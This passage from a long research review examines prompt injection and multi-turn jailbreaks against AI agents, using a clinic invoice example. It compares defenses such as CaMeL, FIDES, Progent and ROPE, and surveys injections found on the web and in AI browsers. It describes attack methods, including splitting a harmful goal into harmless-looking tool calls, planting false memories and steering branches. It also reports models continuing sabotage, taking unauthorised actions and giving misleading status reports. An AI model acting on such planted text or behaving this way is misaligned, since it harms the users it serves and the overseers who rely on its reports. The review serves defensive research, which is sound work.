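The single message was a static attack from an older benchmark, while the longer attack could adapt, so GPT-5.1's tenfold increase may reflect a better attacker as well as a longer attack. The two zeros for Claude are evidence against the idea that enough turns will wear down any model, though this test allowed only five turns.

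Claude was much more vulnerable when a malicious user led it through a series of tool calls that each looked harmless. These attacks succeeded 73.3% of the time, compared with 27.2% when the user tried to persuade it to carry out a harmful task. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that detect a harmful request but miss its parts. Researchers who favour evaluating whole runs seem right here to object to scoring single steps, because a test that checked each call separately might have found nothing wrong.

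#### Measuring the time to the first jailbreak

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, built STING, a system that plays a malicious user with a plan in several phases. STING succeeds only if the agent completes every phase. If the agent refuses, STING can rephrase and try again, with up to ten turns per plan and up to ten plans per request.

Their analysis borrows from medical statistics, where researchers study the time until a patient dies or relapses. Here "time" is the number of strategies tried, so it isn't the number of steps in a run. If T is the number of the first strategy that works, then

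D(s) = P(T ≤ s)

is the chance that an attacker has succeeded by strategy s, and

h(s) = P(T = s | T ≥ s)

is the hazard, or the chance that strategy s works when all the earlier ones have failed.

Talokar and colleagues add up D(1) through D(10) to get a score they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. Suppose attackers break two agents on half of all requests, always on the first strategy for one agent and always on the tenth for the other. The ordinary success rate is 50% for both, but the new score is 5 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. The second agent is much more resistant to an attacker with little time.

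The hazard can fall even when the agent is no more cautious than before. In the earlier example with five easy and five hard scenarios, it starts at 20% and soon falls almost to zero, because the attacker breaks the easy scenarios and only the hard ones remain. A fair test of whether the agent grows more cautious has to track the hazard within each scenario. Talokar and colleagues gave each harmful goal its own baseline for a similar reason when they compared attacks in different languages.

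On 176 prompts based on *AgentHarm*, STING raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's harm score from 16.0% with the original single request to 32.3%, and Qwen3-Next's from 35.1% to 72.7%. The increase was small for Gemini 3 Flash, from 45.9% to 50.9%. Limiting STING to five strategies instead of ten lowered the scores by only about 9% on average, so most of its advantage came from the first five.

These gains combine the effects of extra turns and extra attempts. STING's score is the best result from up to ten strategies, while the single request had only one try, so some of the increase would have appeared even if extra turns made no difference. More turns and attempts aren't enough by themselves, since a multi-turn method designed for chatbots did worse than the single request on all five models.

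### After the first failure

An agent's chance of failing may be quite different after its first failure, because the planted text and the record of the agent following it may still be in its context. The clearest sign that this can matter comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 sometimes continued sabotage that it would not have begun.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, studied a related problem in eight open-weight models. They built 192 workplace tasks in 42 fields, paused each run just before an important action, and resumed it twice from the same point. In one continuation, they gave the model a neutral reminder to review the remaining work. In the other, they also asked it to consider safety and permissions.

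In tasks that offered an unauthorised action, Qwen3-14B took it under both the neutral and the safety reminder 85.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. The safety reminder turned failed or unsafe runs into safe, completed ones most often for Gemma-3-12B, in 19.3% of cases. It also sometimes hurt performance on harmless tasks. In 13.1% of those comparisons, Mistral-Small-24B finished the work with the neutral reminder but not with the safety reminder.

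These rates don't establish that an earlier jailbreak caused the unsafe behaviour, although the paper's title suggests it did. The rates combine runs that still contained the jailbreak text with runs in which the researchers had replaced it with harmless text, so Qwen3-14B may take unauthorised actions whatever came before. The study also doesn't test whether a jailbreak in one task makes the agent less safe in the next. It follows later actions in the same run, and "cross-task" in the title refers to predicting results on tasks the predictor hasn't seen.

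The evidence for effects across tasks is stronger when an agent has a memory that planted text can enter, as in the early demonstration by Greshake and colleagues. *AgentLAB* includes attacks in which planted text becomes a false memory that later makes a harmful request seem normal. These attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the benchmark's other attacks that used planted text to add a task never succeeded against that model.

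How long a takeover's effects last can matter more than how often takeovers occur. In the clinic example, ten takeovers in 10,000 tasks would normally affect ten tasks. If each one left something in the agent's memory that corrupted the next hundred tasks, they could affect about a thousand. The formula for repeated exposure gives only the chance of at least one takeover, not the number of tasks affected.

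Failures can also make later harm less likely. An employee who spots an odd email may switch the agent off, and a provider may block an account after several suspicious requests. A test that resets everything after each attempt leaves out this protection.

### Ordinary mistakes in long runs

According to a well-known argument, language models must go wrong in long outputs even if nobody attacks them. If each token has a small chance e of being a mistake, the chance of no mistakes in n tokens is (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. With an average of one mistake per 10,000 tokens, a run of 20,000 tokens would contain at least one mistake 86% of the time.

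The arithmetic is correct, but the argument holds only if mistakes are permanent. Many wrong tokens have no consequences. Agents can also notice and fix some mistakes, as when a coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and corrects a typo. The risk over a long run depends on how often an agent makes a mistake that it doesn't recover from, and nobody can calculate that from the number of tokens.

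The success of crafted attacks over several turns doesn't support this argument either. In MT-AgentRisk, *AgentLAB* and STING, someone with a harmful goal chose what the agent would see at each stage. Those results show that a planned sequence can get an agent to do things it would otherwise refuse, not that random errors would build up into a harmful action when no one intends harm. Even the unrelated tasks in MT-AgentRisk only made it easier to complete a harmful goal that was already present.

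Research on reliability provides better evidence on ordinary mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most of the tasks were questions that required research or web browsing. The study covers failures to complete tasks, so it isn't direct evidence about attacks or refusals.

They describe a case, from another published set of runs, in which a small mistake spoiled a long run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and then sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for an answer.

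In the 95 failures, the original mistake usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the mistake and its visible result was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

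This pattern seems to fit an early mistake that goes uncorrected better than a small, constant risk at every step. If constant risk were the only cause, the fatal mistake would come, on average, about halfway through a failed run. The early steps are therefore a good place for extra checks.

But the study's design exaggerates the pattern. The protocol records the earliest mistake that led to the failure, which favours early positions. An agent that gets stuck, like the one waiting for Alex Turner, also lengthens its run, so its mistake appears earlier as a share of the total. Most importantly, the sample contains only failures. Runs in which an agent made a mistake and fixed it would mostly have succeeded, so they would have been left out. It isn't surprising that the researchers found no full recoveries, and we can't use the study to estimate how often agents recover in general.

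A Claude model also did all the annotation, with one instance reading each run. People had already marked the step they considered decisive in 88 runs, and in 37 of those the model placed the original mistake at an earlier step. These placements could be correct, because an early error may only become decisive later, but the model could also be biased toward finding early causes.

The result about unused evidence is probably the most relevant to security. A long run gives a monitor more chances to notice a problem, but in these runs most of those chances went unused. The study found that a separate checker reading the unused evidence could have caught many of the errors. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the others, the fault was often in a plan that the restored agent would have followed again.

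### An experiment that could separate the effects

The best experiment would change one source of risk at a time, using a current model in a closed environment. Every scenario would need many runs, because averages over easy and hard scenarios can hide what happens in each.

A test of ordinary mistakes would run the agent on harmless tasks, with no attack, for 10, 100 or 1,000 steps and use software to count unauthorised actions. If random errors accumulate, the rate of unauthorised actions per step should stay level or rise as runs get longer. A falling rate would suggest that agents recover or become more careful.

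To measure repeated exposure, testers would keep the run length fixed and vary the number of planted pages. They would estimate pᵢ, the takeover rate for each scenario with one planted page, then check whether 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n predicts the rate when n is five or twenty-five pages. The pages should contain different attacks in some runs and identical ones in others. If identical pages added much less risk than different ones, the clinic's risk would depend more on the variety of attacks than on the number of pages.

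A separate test is needed to show whether a planted page's position in a run matters. Testers could place the same page after 5 steps of harmless work in some runs and after 500 in others, then let the agent continue for the same number of steps. Since the page would have equal time to take effect, any difference in how often it succeeds would come from the earlier work.

For changed odds, the method in *Jailbreak Context Lingers* is a good starting point. Testers would pause a run after the agent's first harmful action and make two copies. They would leave one unchanged, and in the other they would remove the action from the agent's history and undo its effects. Continuing both copies many times would show how much the first failure affects later ones:

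relative risk = P(later harmful action | failure kept) / P(later harmful action | failure removed)

A ratio near 1 would mean a bad step is mostly an isolated event, while a high ratio would mean stopping the agent after its first failure would help a lot. Removing the harmful action but leaving the planted text in place would show which of the two causes the later harm. Repeating the test in a new session would show whether the effect persists through memory.

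To test for assembled harm, testers would give the agent the same harmful goal in one, three or ten parts, with the same total number of tries. Keeping the number of tries equal would remove the advantage that STING gets from its extra strategies. Some runs would include unrelated tasks between the parts, to separate the effect of a longer run from the effect of dividing the goal.

The experiment would need about 1,100 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the takeover rate from 2% to 4% at the usual significance level. Detecting rarer failures would take many more. That many short runs would be affordable, but runs of 1,000 steps would cost much more, so testers might begin with runs that resume from a saved point just before the decisive step.

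## Limits placed outside the model

Even a well-trained model will occasionally follow a planted instruction, and the damage then depends on what the surrounding software lets it do. A limit outside the model is a rule that ordinary software enforces on an agent's actions, whatever the model outputs. Security engineers trust such rules more than training because the wording of a web page has no effect on them.

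The difficulty is to block an attacker's action while allowing the same kind of action when the user wants it. Suppose an employee tells the clinic's agent to pay an invoice that the cleaning company has emailed. The agent has to open the invoice, find the account number and the amount, and make a bank transfer. Someone who tampers with the invoice, or sends a convincing fake, could

- add an instruction to email a patient's file to an outside address,
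- add an instruction to pay a second account,
- replace the cleaning company's account number, or
- raise the amount.

The added instructions call for actions the employee never requested. If the account number or amount is false, the agent still makes one payment for one invoice, as the employee asked.

### How CaMeL handles the invoice

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, splits the work between two language models, an idea Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A planner reads the trusted request and chooses the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the interpreter carries out the plan. For the invoice, the steps would be roughly these:

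1. The planner reads the employee's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that fetches the cleaning company's latest email, extracts an account number and an amount, and pays that amount to that account.
2. The interpreter starts the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the two values in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, which is a looser use of the word than Hardy's.
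5. Before the payment, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The program contains one payment and no email to an outsider. The planner wrote it without access to the invoice, so nothing in the invoice can add a step. Both added instructions therefore fail, even if they completely fool the quarantined model.

A false account number gets through the first four steps, because the program takes the number from the invoice whether it is genuine or not. Only the policy can stop it. One of the sample policies in *CaMeLoT* amounts to this:

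allow payment only if NOT (recipient is untrusted OR amount is untrusted)

That rule blocks the false account number, but it also blocks the real one, because both come from the same document. A rule that accepted account numbers from invoices would let both through.

The tags therefore help only if the policy checks the right ones. In a worked example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model takes an address from an untrusted email, and the address correctly keeps its untrusted tag. But the sample policy requires only that the subject and body be trusted, so the software sends the message anyway.

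CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, while the program runs. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the complete program beforehand, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring an approval step before every payment. If a program breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the problem and can write a new program.

### Labels, permissions and origins

Microsoft's FIDES also labels data, but its planner can choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every value two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When an agent combines values x and y, the result is trusted only if both were, and

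readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so the result is open only to people who could read both. The software then enforces two rules: a consequential action must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to its permitted readers. The second rule would keep a patient's file from an outside address even if an attacker had fully taken over the agent.

FIDES keeps the planner's context trusted by storing untrusted text in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading. If the planner needs information about the text, an isolated model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer has much less influence than one who controls a paragraph, so a policy can reasonably allow the planner to use that answer. Restricted answers don't help when the agent needs the full text of something, such as an account number.

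Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, instead limit which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A rule might allow payments to one account only, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Planted text could fool that model too, so a separate program compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change to a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

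A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any change that adds a permission needs approval.

This works well against the instruction to email a patient's file, because paying an invoice doesn't require sending email. It is weaker against a false account number, because Progent doesn't track where a value came from. If the first policy allows payments to any account, a new rule added after the agent reads the invoice could limit payments to the number on it. Progent would apply that rule without asking anyone, because it narrows the policy, even if the number were the attacker's.

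*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks the origin of each sensitive value against a rule for the particular task. It accepts three origins: the user's request, a source the user named whose identity the platform can verify, and the user's own protected records. A language model that reads only trusted input, mainly the request, decides which of these may supply each value. Ordinary software then checks that the exact value appears in an accepted source. ROPE doesn't fix the sequence of calls, so the agent can change its plan during the task.

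One test of ROPE closely resembles the clinic's problem. A user asked an agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. No attacker was involved. The agent downloaded the bill and tried to pay, but ROPE blocked the transfer because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so the bill went unpaid. ROPE would have blocked a transfer to an attacker's account number for the same reason.

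The clinic is better off than that user because it has paid its cleaners before. If the rule takes the account number from the clinic's payment records, it allows the legitimate payment and blocks any payment to a new number. The employee could instead name the cleaning company as a source, and ROPE would then accept a number in an email from the company's verified address. It wouldn't accept one from an unsigned attachment, and it wouldn't protect the clinic if the attacker had taken over the company's email account.

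### Asking the employee

When a rule can't separate good payments from bad ones, software can ask the user to approve each payment. But people get used to saying yes, which Costa and colleagues call "confirmation fatigue". Users of Claude Code did this when they approved nearly all of its requests.

Asking people for approval less often probably helps. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy changes added a permission and so needed approval. When a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission, no attacks succeeded. But someone reviewing permissions for a security experiment is presumably more alert than an employee with many invoices to process.

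A prompt can also leave out information the employee needs. When deciding whether to pay a certain account, a careful employee may check the account number against the invoice and find that they match, because the attacker changed the invoice. A better prompt would include a warning that the clinic paid a different account last time.

The next table shows whether each limit would stop each change to the invoice, assuming that CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE have strict rules about payments.

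| Planted change | CaMeL or FIDES | Progent | ROPE | Asking the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to email a patient's file | Yes | Yes, unless someone approves the extra permission | Yes | If the employee reads the prompt |
| Instruction to pay a second account | Yes | If the rule names a single account | Yes | If the employee reads the prompt |
| False account number | Yes, but the honest payment fails too | Not if the rule takes the number from the invoice | Yes, but the honest payment fails too unless the account is on record | If the employee checks an older invoice |
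| Higher amount | Yes, but the honest payment fails too | Not if the rule takes the amount from the invoice | Only if the clinic also restricts where amounts come from | If the employee knows the price |

In all of these systems, the clinic could set the account number from its own records. The amount is harder to set this way because cleaning bills vary and the new total may appear only on the invoice. A contract or purchase order could supply an expected price. If neither does, a cap on payments would at least limit the loss.

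### When the document is supposed to supply the value

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Instruction Override* that planted text is an attack because its source lacks authority over a decision, whether or not the text reads like an instruction. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user says that the shop's order record determines the refund. The record gives $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99. The buyer has the authority to describe the damage but not to set the refund.

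Researchers built 90 cases in which the attack tampers with the user's task instead of adding another, and tested five models on them. Attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with one that restricts tool calls. The restriction had little effect because the attacks generally used tools the task needed. A defence that detects and removes planted text reduced the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that stated the attacker's goal directly, but left it at 12.1% for those that made a false claim about the current situation.

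These cases were solvable because the user always said which source should settle the question. If the employee says only "pay this invoice", they give the invoice authority over both the account and the amount. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a false figure would then be misinformation. Tracking where the figure came from would not reveal that it was false, and detecting the error would ordinarily take independent evidence.

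### Near-elimination of attacks, and the price

Limits placed outside the model have reduced attack success rates to almost nothing on standard tests. The results below come from each system's designers, who tested against static attacks.

| System | Test and model | Successful attacks: undefended → defended | Tasks completed: undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | None with CaMeL, among the attacks it is meant to stop | 84% → 77% |
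| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% → 0.3% | 47% → 37% |

CaMeL's completion rates come from runs under attack, while those for FIDES and ROPE come from runs without an attack. Progent's 1.0% is for the case where a careless user approves every added permission.

The FIDES paper reports that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. But it completed about 40% fewer tasks than an agent under no rules, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings. The loss was especially large in banking, where completion fell from 99% to 53%. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks payments once untrusted text has entered the planner's context.

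Some of the loss was due to the model. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, mainly because o1 was better at working with hidden variables. Today's models would probably lose even less.

How much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness also depends heavily on the kind of task. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, and agents often have to change their plans partway through. When Ma and colleagues tested rivals to their own system on it, Progent completed 6.7% of tasks and CaMeL completed none. They may not have set up these systems as well as the designers would, but the difference from the AgentDojo results is still too large to ignore.

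ROPE stops agents from completing some legitimate tasks, mainly because the agent needs a value that appears only in text an attacker could have written, like the account number on the electricity bill. In 411 runs with no attack, agents using ROPE failed 215 tasks. ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of these, and in 83 of those 96 the agent needed such a value. Most of the other 119 failures also occurred without ROPE.

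### Attackers that adapt to the limits

Static attacks made many earlier defences look much stronger than they were, so these results also need to be checked against adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a language model kept revising. It found that static tests often overstated protection, although some limits on what an agent may do remained effective.

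Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem most directly in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They compare seven systems, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, but ran their own attacks only against Progent. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three of AgentDojo's four settings. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to fool the model that writes Progent's rules did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

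This is encouraging but weak evidence. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and the team suspects that disguising it made the agent less likely to obey it. One of the three settings had no successful attacks even without Progent. The team also works for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. With the defense, task completion fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

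ROPE has faced a somewhat harder test, in which Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo against it and several rivals on AgentDyn. The revised attacks had almost no effect on ROPE, because it checks where a value such as an account number came from, and rewording an attack can't change that. DRIFT instead has a language model judge whether an action fits the user's request, and rewording can change the model's judgement. With Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate against DRIFT rose from 7.1% to 28.5%.

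The same reasoning explains why none of *AgentLAB*'s attacks, which spread a harmful goal over several steps, succeeded against ROPE. Spreading out an attack changes when the agent reads each part, but the attacker's account number still has no accepted source. The attacks succeeded against undefended agents 29% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Progent let through 8.7% of them on GPT-4o-mini and 15.1% on Qwen3-235B. Agents with ROPE completed 41% to 47% of their tasks during the attacks.

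*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks with several steps using software that gives the whole run one risk budget, so a risky early step leaves less of the budget for later ones. On Llama 3 70B, this reduced the success rate of indirect prompt injection from 45.5% to 14%. A language model supplies part of the risk score, so the limit still depends partly on a model's judgement.

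Limits outside the model still fail in some ways. CaMeL's designers found that private information could leak indirectly from a program that obeyed every rule. ROPE let through 51 static attacks across all its tests. In 23, the harm was only in what the agent told its user, and software that checks tool calls can't stop an agent from giving bad advice. In another 21, the harm was in the text of a message to a legitimate recipient. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to untrusted content.

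Agents that type free-form commands into a terminal may be especially hard to limit. *INFUSE* adapted Progent and CaMeL's approach to such an agent and found no measurable improvement, whereas a defence within the model did help. One command can do almost anything, so rules about tools probably restrict such an agent less. The result applies only to these adaptations, and a sandbox might work better.

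For a narrower task, such as keeping a secret, ordinary code can work better than relying on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets, while a filter on the model's replies leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A filter can search for a known secret, but it can't catch wrong payments this way because there is no list of them to search for.

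### Blocking an action without discouraging it

*Mind the GAP* also tested whether blocking forbidden tool calls makes models attempt fewer of them, and found no detectable effect. With a neutral prompt, the share of runs with a forbidden attempt changed by at most 4.5 percentage points for any model, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points.

The test's design made this result almost inevitable. A model learned about the block only when the software denied a call, and by then the run counted as a failure, so the test couldn't show whether a model became more careful after a denial or whether an advance warning would have helped.

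The lack of deterrence matters little if the block holds, because the aim is to prevent the action. Blocking forbidden calls and removing personal data from tool results reduced leaks of that data in the models' replies. The share of runs with a leak fell by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 31 for GLM-4.7, with the other models in between.

Attempts to break the rules matter when the rules have gaps, because a model that keeps trying is more likely to find one. They are also a useful warning. If the clinic's agent tries to email a patient's file while paying a cleaning bill, the software could block the call, stop the run and alert someone.

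### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

A planner that never sees untrusted text can plan how to pay an invoice, because the steps are the same for every invoice. It can't plan for a request such as "follow the insurer's instructions for appealing this claim", because the steps are on the insurer's website. Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if no single sequence of actions works for all possible data. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks are data dependent.

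One solution is to write a plan with branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes branches for several possible situations in advance, and the agent follows one based on what appears on the screen. An attacker can't add a branch, but can alter a page so that the agent takes a harmful one that already exists.

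Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that such attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against this version of CaMeL, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent. Their system, COBRA, also restricts the values and destinations that each branch may use. It reduced the success rate to zero, with 97% utility on harmless tasks. They designed the benchmark around this one kind of attack, so the result is weaker evidence of how COBRA would perform in open-ended browsing, where nobody can list the branches beforehand.

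Vague requests are a problem for other defences too. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded much more often when the action depended on the content than when the user named it. Employees can reduce the risk by being specific, but people often use an agent because they don't want to work out the details. For open-ended browsing, the clinic may have to choose between letting web pages influence important actions and asking the employee before each one.

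### A test of limits against training

The best test would compare two copies of one current model, one with injection training and one without, and run each on the same tasks with and without an outside limit. Some evidence already suggests that injection training and outside limits can work together. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 alone and 0.5% of the time with Progent, but those attacks were static.

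For each of the four combinations, an outside team would develop new attacks against the complete system, with the same budget each time. The testers would count harmful actions that took effect, because counting blocked attempts would make a working limit look useless. They would also record how often the agent asked for approval and how many ordinary tasks it completed, because a limit that stops every attack by blocking half the work should not count as better than training.

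The security engineers would have the better case for making limits the default if new attackers regularly broke the trained model but not the limits, and the agent still completed nearly as many tasks. The laboratories would have the better case if the trained model resisted the attacks and the limits mostly blocked legitimate work. The answer could well differ between tasks, so the testers should report results for payments, email and open-ended browsing separately.

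The tasks should include invoices with false account numbers, some from suppliers the clinic has paid before and some from new ones. For a known supplier, a good limit should block payment to the false account and still allow payment to the real one. For a new supplier, the agent may have no evidence that the number is false, so the test should also measure how often the agent asks someone to confirm the account through another channel.

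## Attacks found outside the laboratory

Laboratory tests measure what an agent does after it reads an attack. Harm also depends on how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary use and what those attacks are designed to do. Security companies, academics and journalists have written about this, but they often use "attack" for four different things.

Hidden instructions for AI agents on an insurer's website are planted text, which may never have fooled an agent. If a researcher runs their own copy of a clinic's agent and it follows such instructions and leaks a dummy file, that is a demonstration on a real product. A confirmed compromise requires evidence of a real victim, such as logs recording that the clinic's agent read the page and sent out a patient's file. A measured loss is harm that someone can count, such as money missing from an account.

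### Planted text on the live web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) counted instructions planted in web pages archived by Common Crawl, a public archive. The study covered about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Software searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Some came from tutorials and news articles about injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches and kept only text that served as an instruction to a machine. That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

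About one page in 124,000 therefore contained planted instructions. In the earlier example, the clinic's agent opened 500,000 pages over 10,000 tasks, and one page in 1,000 contained planted instructions. At the measured rate, it would open about four such pages instead of 500. If each still had a 2% chance of causing a takeover, expected takeovers would fall from ten to about 0.08.

Most of the text wasn't meant to steal from anyone either. The team added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and classified all 15,387 by apparent aim, though some had more than one.

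| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Get it to reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. Site operators placed 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl, while comments and other posts by ordinary users accounted for less than 2%. Many benchmarks simulate a stranger planting text on someone else's site, which was rare in this data.

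Human visitors could not see 87% of the instructions, which is not necessarily a sign of malice. About half of all the instructions were in headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers never display. A site owner could have an innocent reason to put a message there, such as wanting to address only machines.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different planted instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. They supplied each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and commercial models with private weights did so in 0.6% of runs across all formats.

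These rates don't measure how often attacks take over agents, since the models had no tools and a run could count as a success if the summary merely came back in German. Some of the apparent resistance arose because a page's full code was too long for some models to process. Still, the text people have actually planted seems to work much less well than the attacks researchers write for benchmarks.

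Google described its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It looked for common phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results, then had people review them. It found pranks, attempts to manipulate search rankings, and messages telling AI systems to stay away. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site authors. Google thought the file-deleting instructions were unlikely to succeed.

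Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from a very small number. In its coverage of the findings, AI News (2026) claimed that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", which treats planted text as confirmed compromises.

Both searches probably missed some of the more dangerous text. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording and many other languages. A malicious site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and show everyone else an ordinary page. Neither search covered email, which is how a false invoice would reach the clinic.

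### Pages that ask agents for money

Attackers can also improve their odds by putting text where an agent is likely to look. The security company Zscaler reported two such campaigns in July 2026. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as documentation for a piece of software and used tricks to rank highly in search results. The site contained hidden text instructing agents to buy a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. For a coding agent searching for that software, the chance of encountering planted text would be far higher than one in 124,000.

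Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a way to pay with no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The payments took place in a closed environment with no real money.

The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to treat it as the real site. No model accepted the fake site when it could compare it with the real DeBank. Without that comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another.

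Anyone can look up payments to the cryptocurrency wallet used in the payment scam. The wallet had received money, but only in larger amounts than the site asked for, which suggests that no agent had paid in cryptocurrency. This doesn't rule out card payments, which leave no public record. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't have proved that an agent was fooled, since the site made the same demand of human visitors.

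Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the attacker may have chosen a small sum to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, many victims might never notice the payment.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incidents monitor, lists the campaigns as a realised harm with "financial losses". That claim goes well beyond the evidence from Zscaler, which found planted text and tested it in a sandbox but did not identify a victim who lost money.

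Separate reports can also cover the same pages, so adding up their totals can count a site twice. At least one website on Zscaler's list had already appeared on Unit 42's list, as reproduced in OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, published its list in the March 2026 report *Fooling AI Agents*.

### Demonstrations on browsers that people use

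Researchers have repeatedly shown that injections can work on commercial products. Browsers with built-in agents are a common target, partly because they weaken a protection the web has relied on since 1995.

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one website from reading or changing a page from another. If an employee has the clinic's patient records open in one tab and a malicious site in the next, the policy stops the malicious site from reading them. It also applies when one page contains another, as when a news site displays an advertisement from a different site. The policy is an example of a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

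A browser agent may be able to read pages from two different sites and type into either. If planted text on one page takes over the agent, the agent can copy information between the pages for the attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Researchers tested seven products in January and February 2026. They carried out a complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas, in which one site obtained data from another. A similar attack would be possible on Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet if an injection succeeded. The researchers didn't demonstrate a successful injection on those three. Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer, mainly because their agents could do less. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work.

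One version of the attack works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to display it inside their pages, which a bank or hospital can forbid. That precaution doesn't remove the danger entirely, because a hostile advertisement inside the sensitive page could also carry out the attack.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a test by the security firm LayerX of six AI browsers and browser extensions. All six copied a harmless text file that stood in for a user's login credentials and sent it to the attacker. None of them flagged this as a violation of its rules.

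The companies' responses to the two studies varied widely. The responses in the middle column come from the University of Washington's news report on its researchers' work.

| Company | Response to the Washington study | Response to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Declined the report | Fixed the problem in Atlas |
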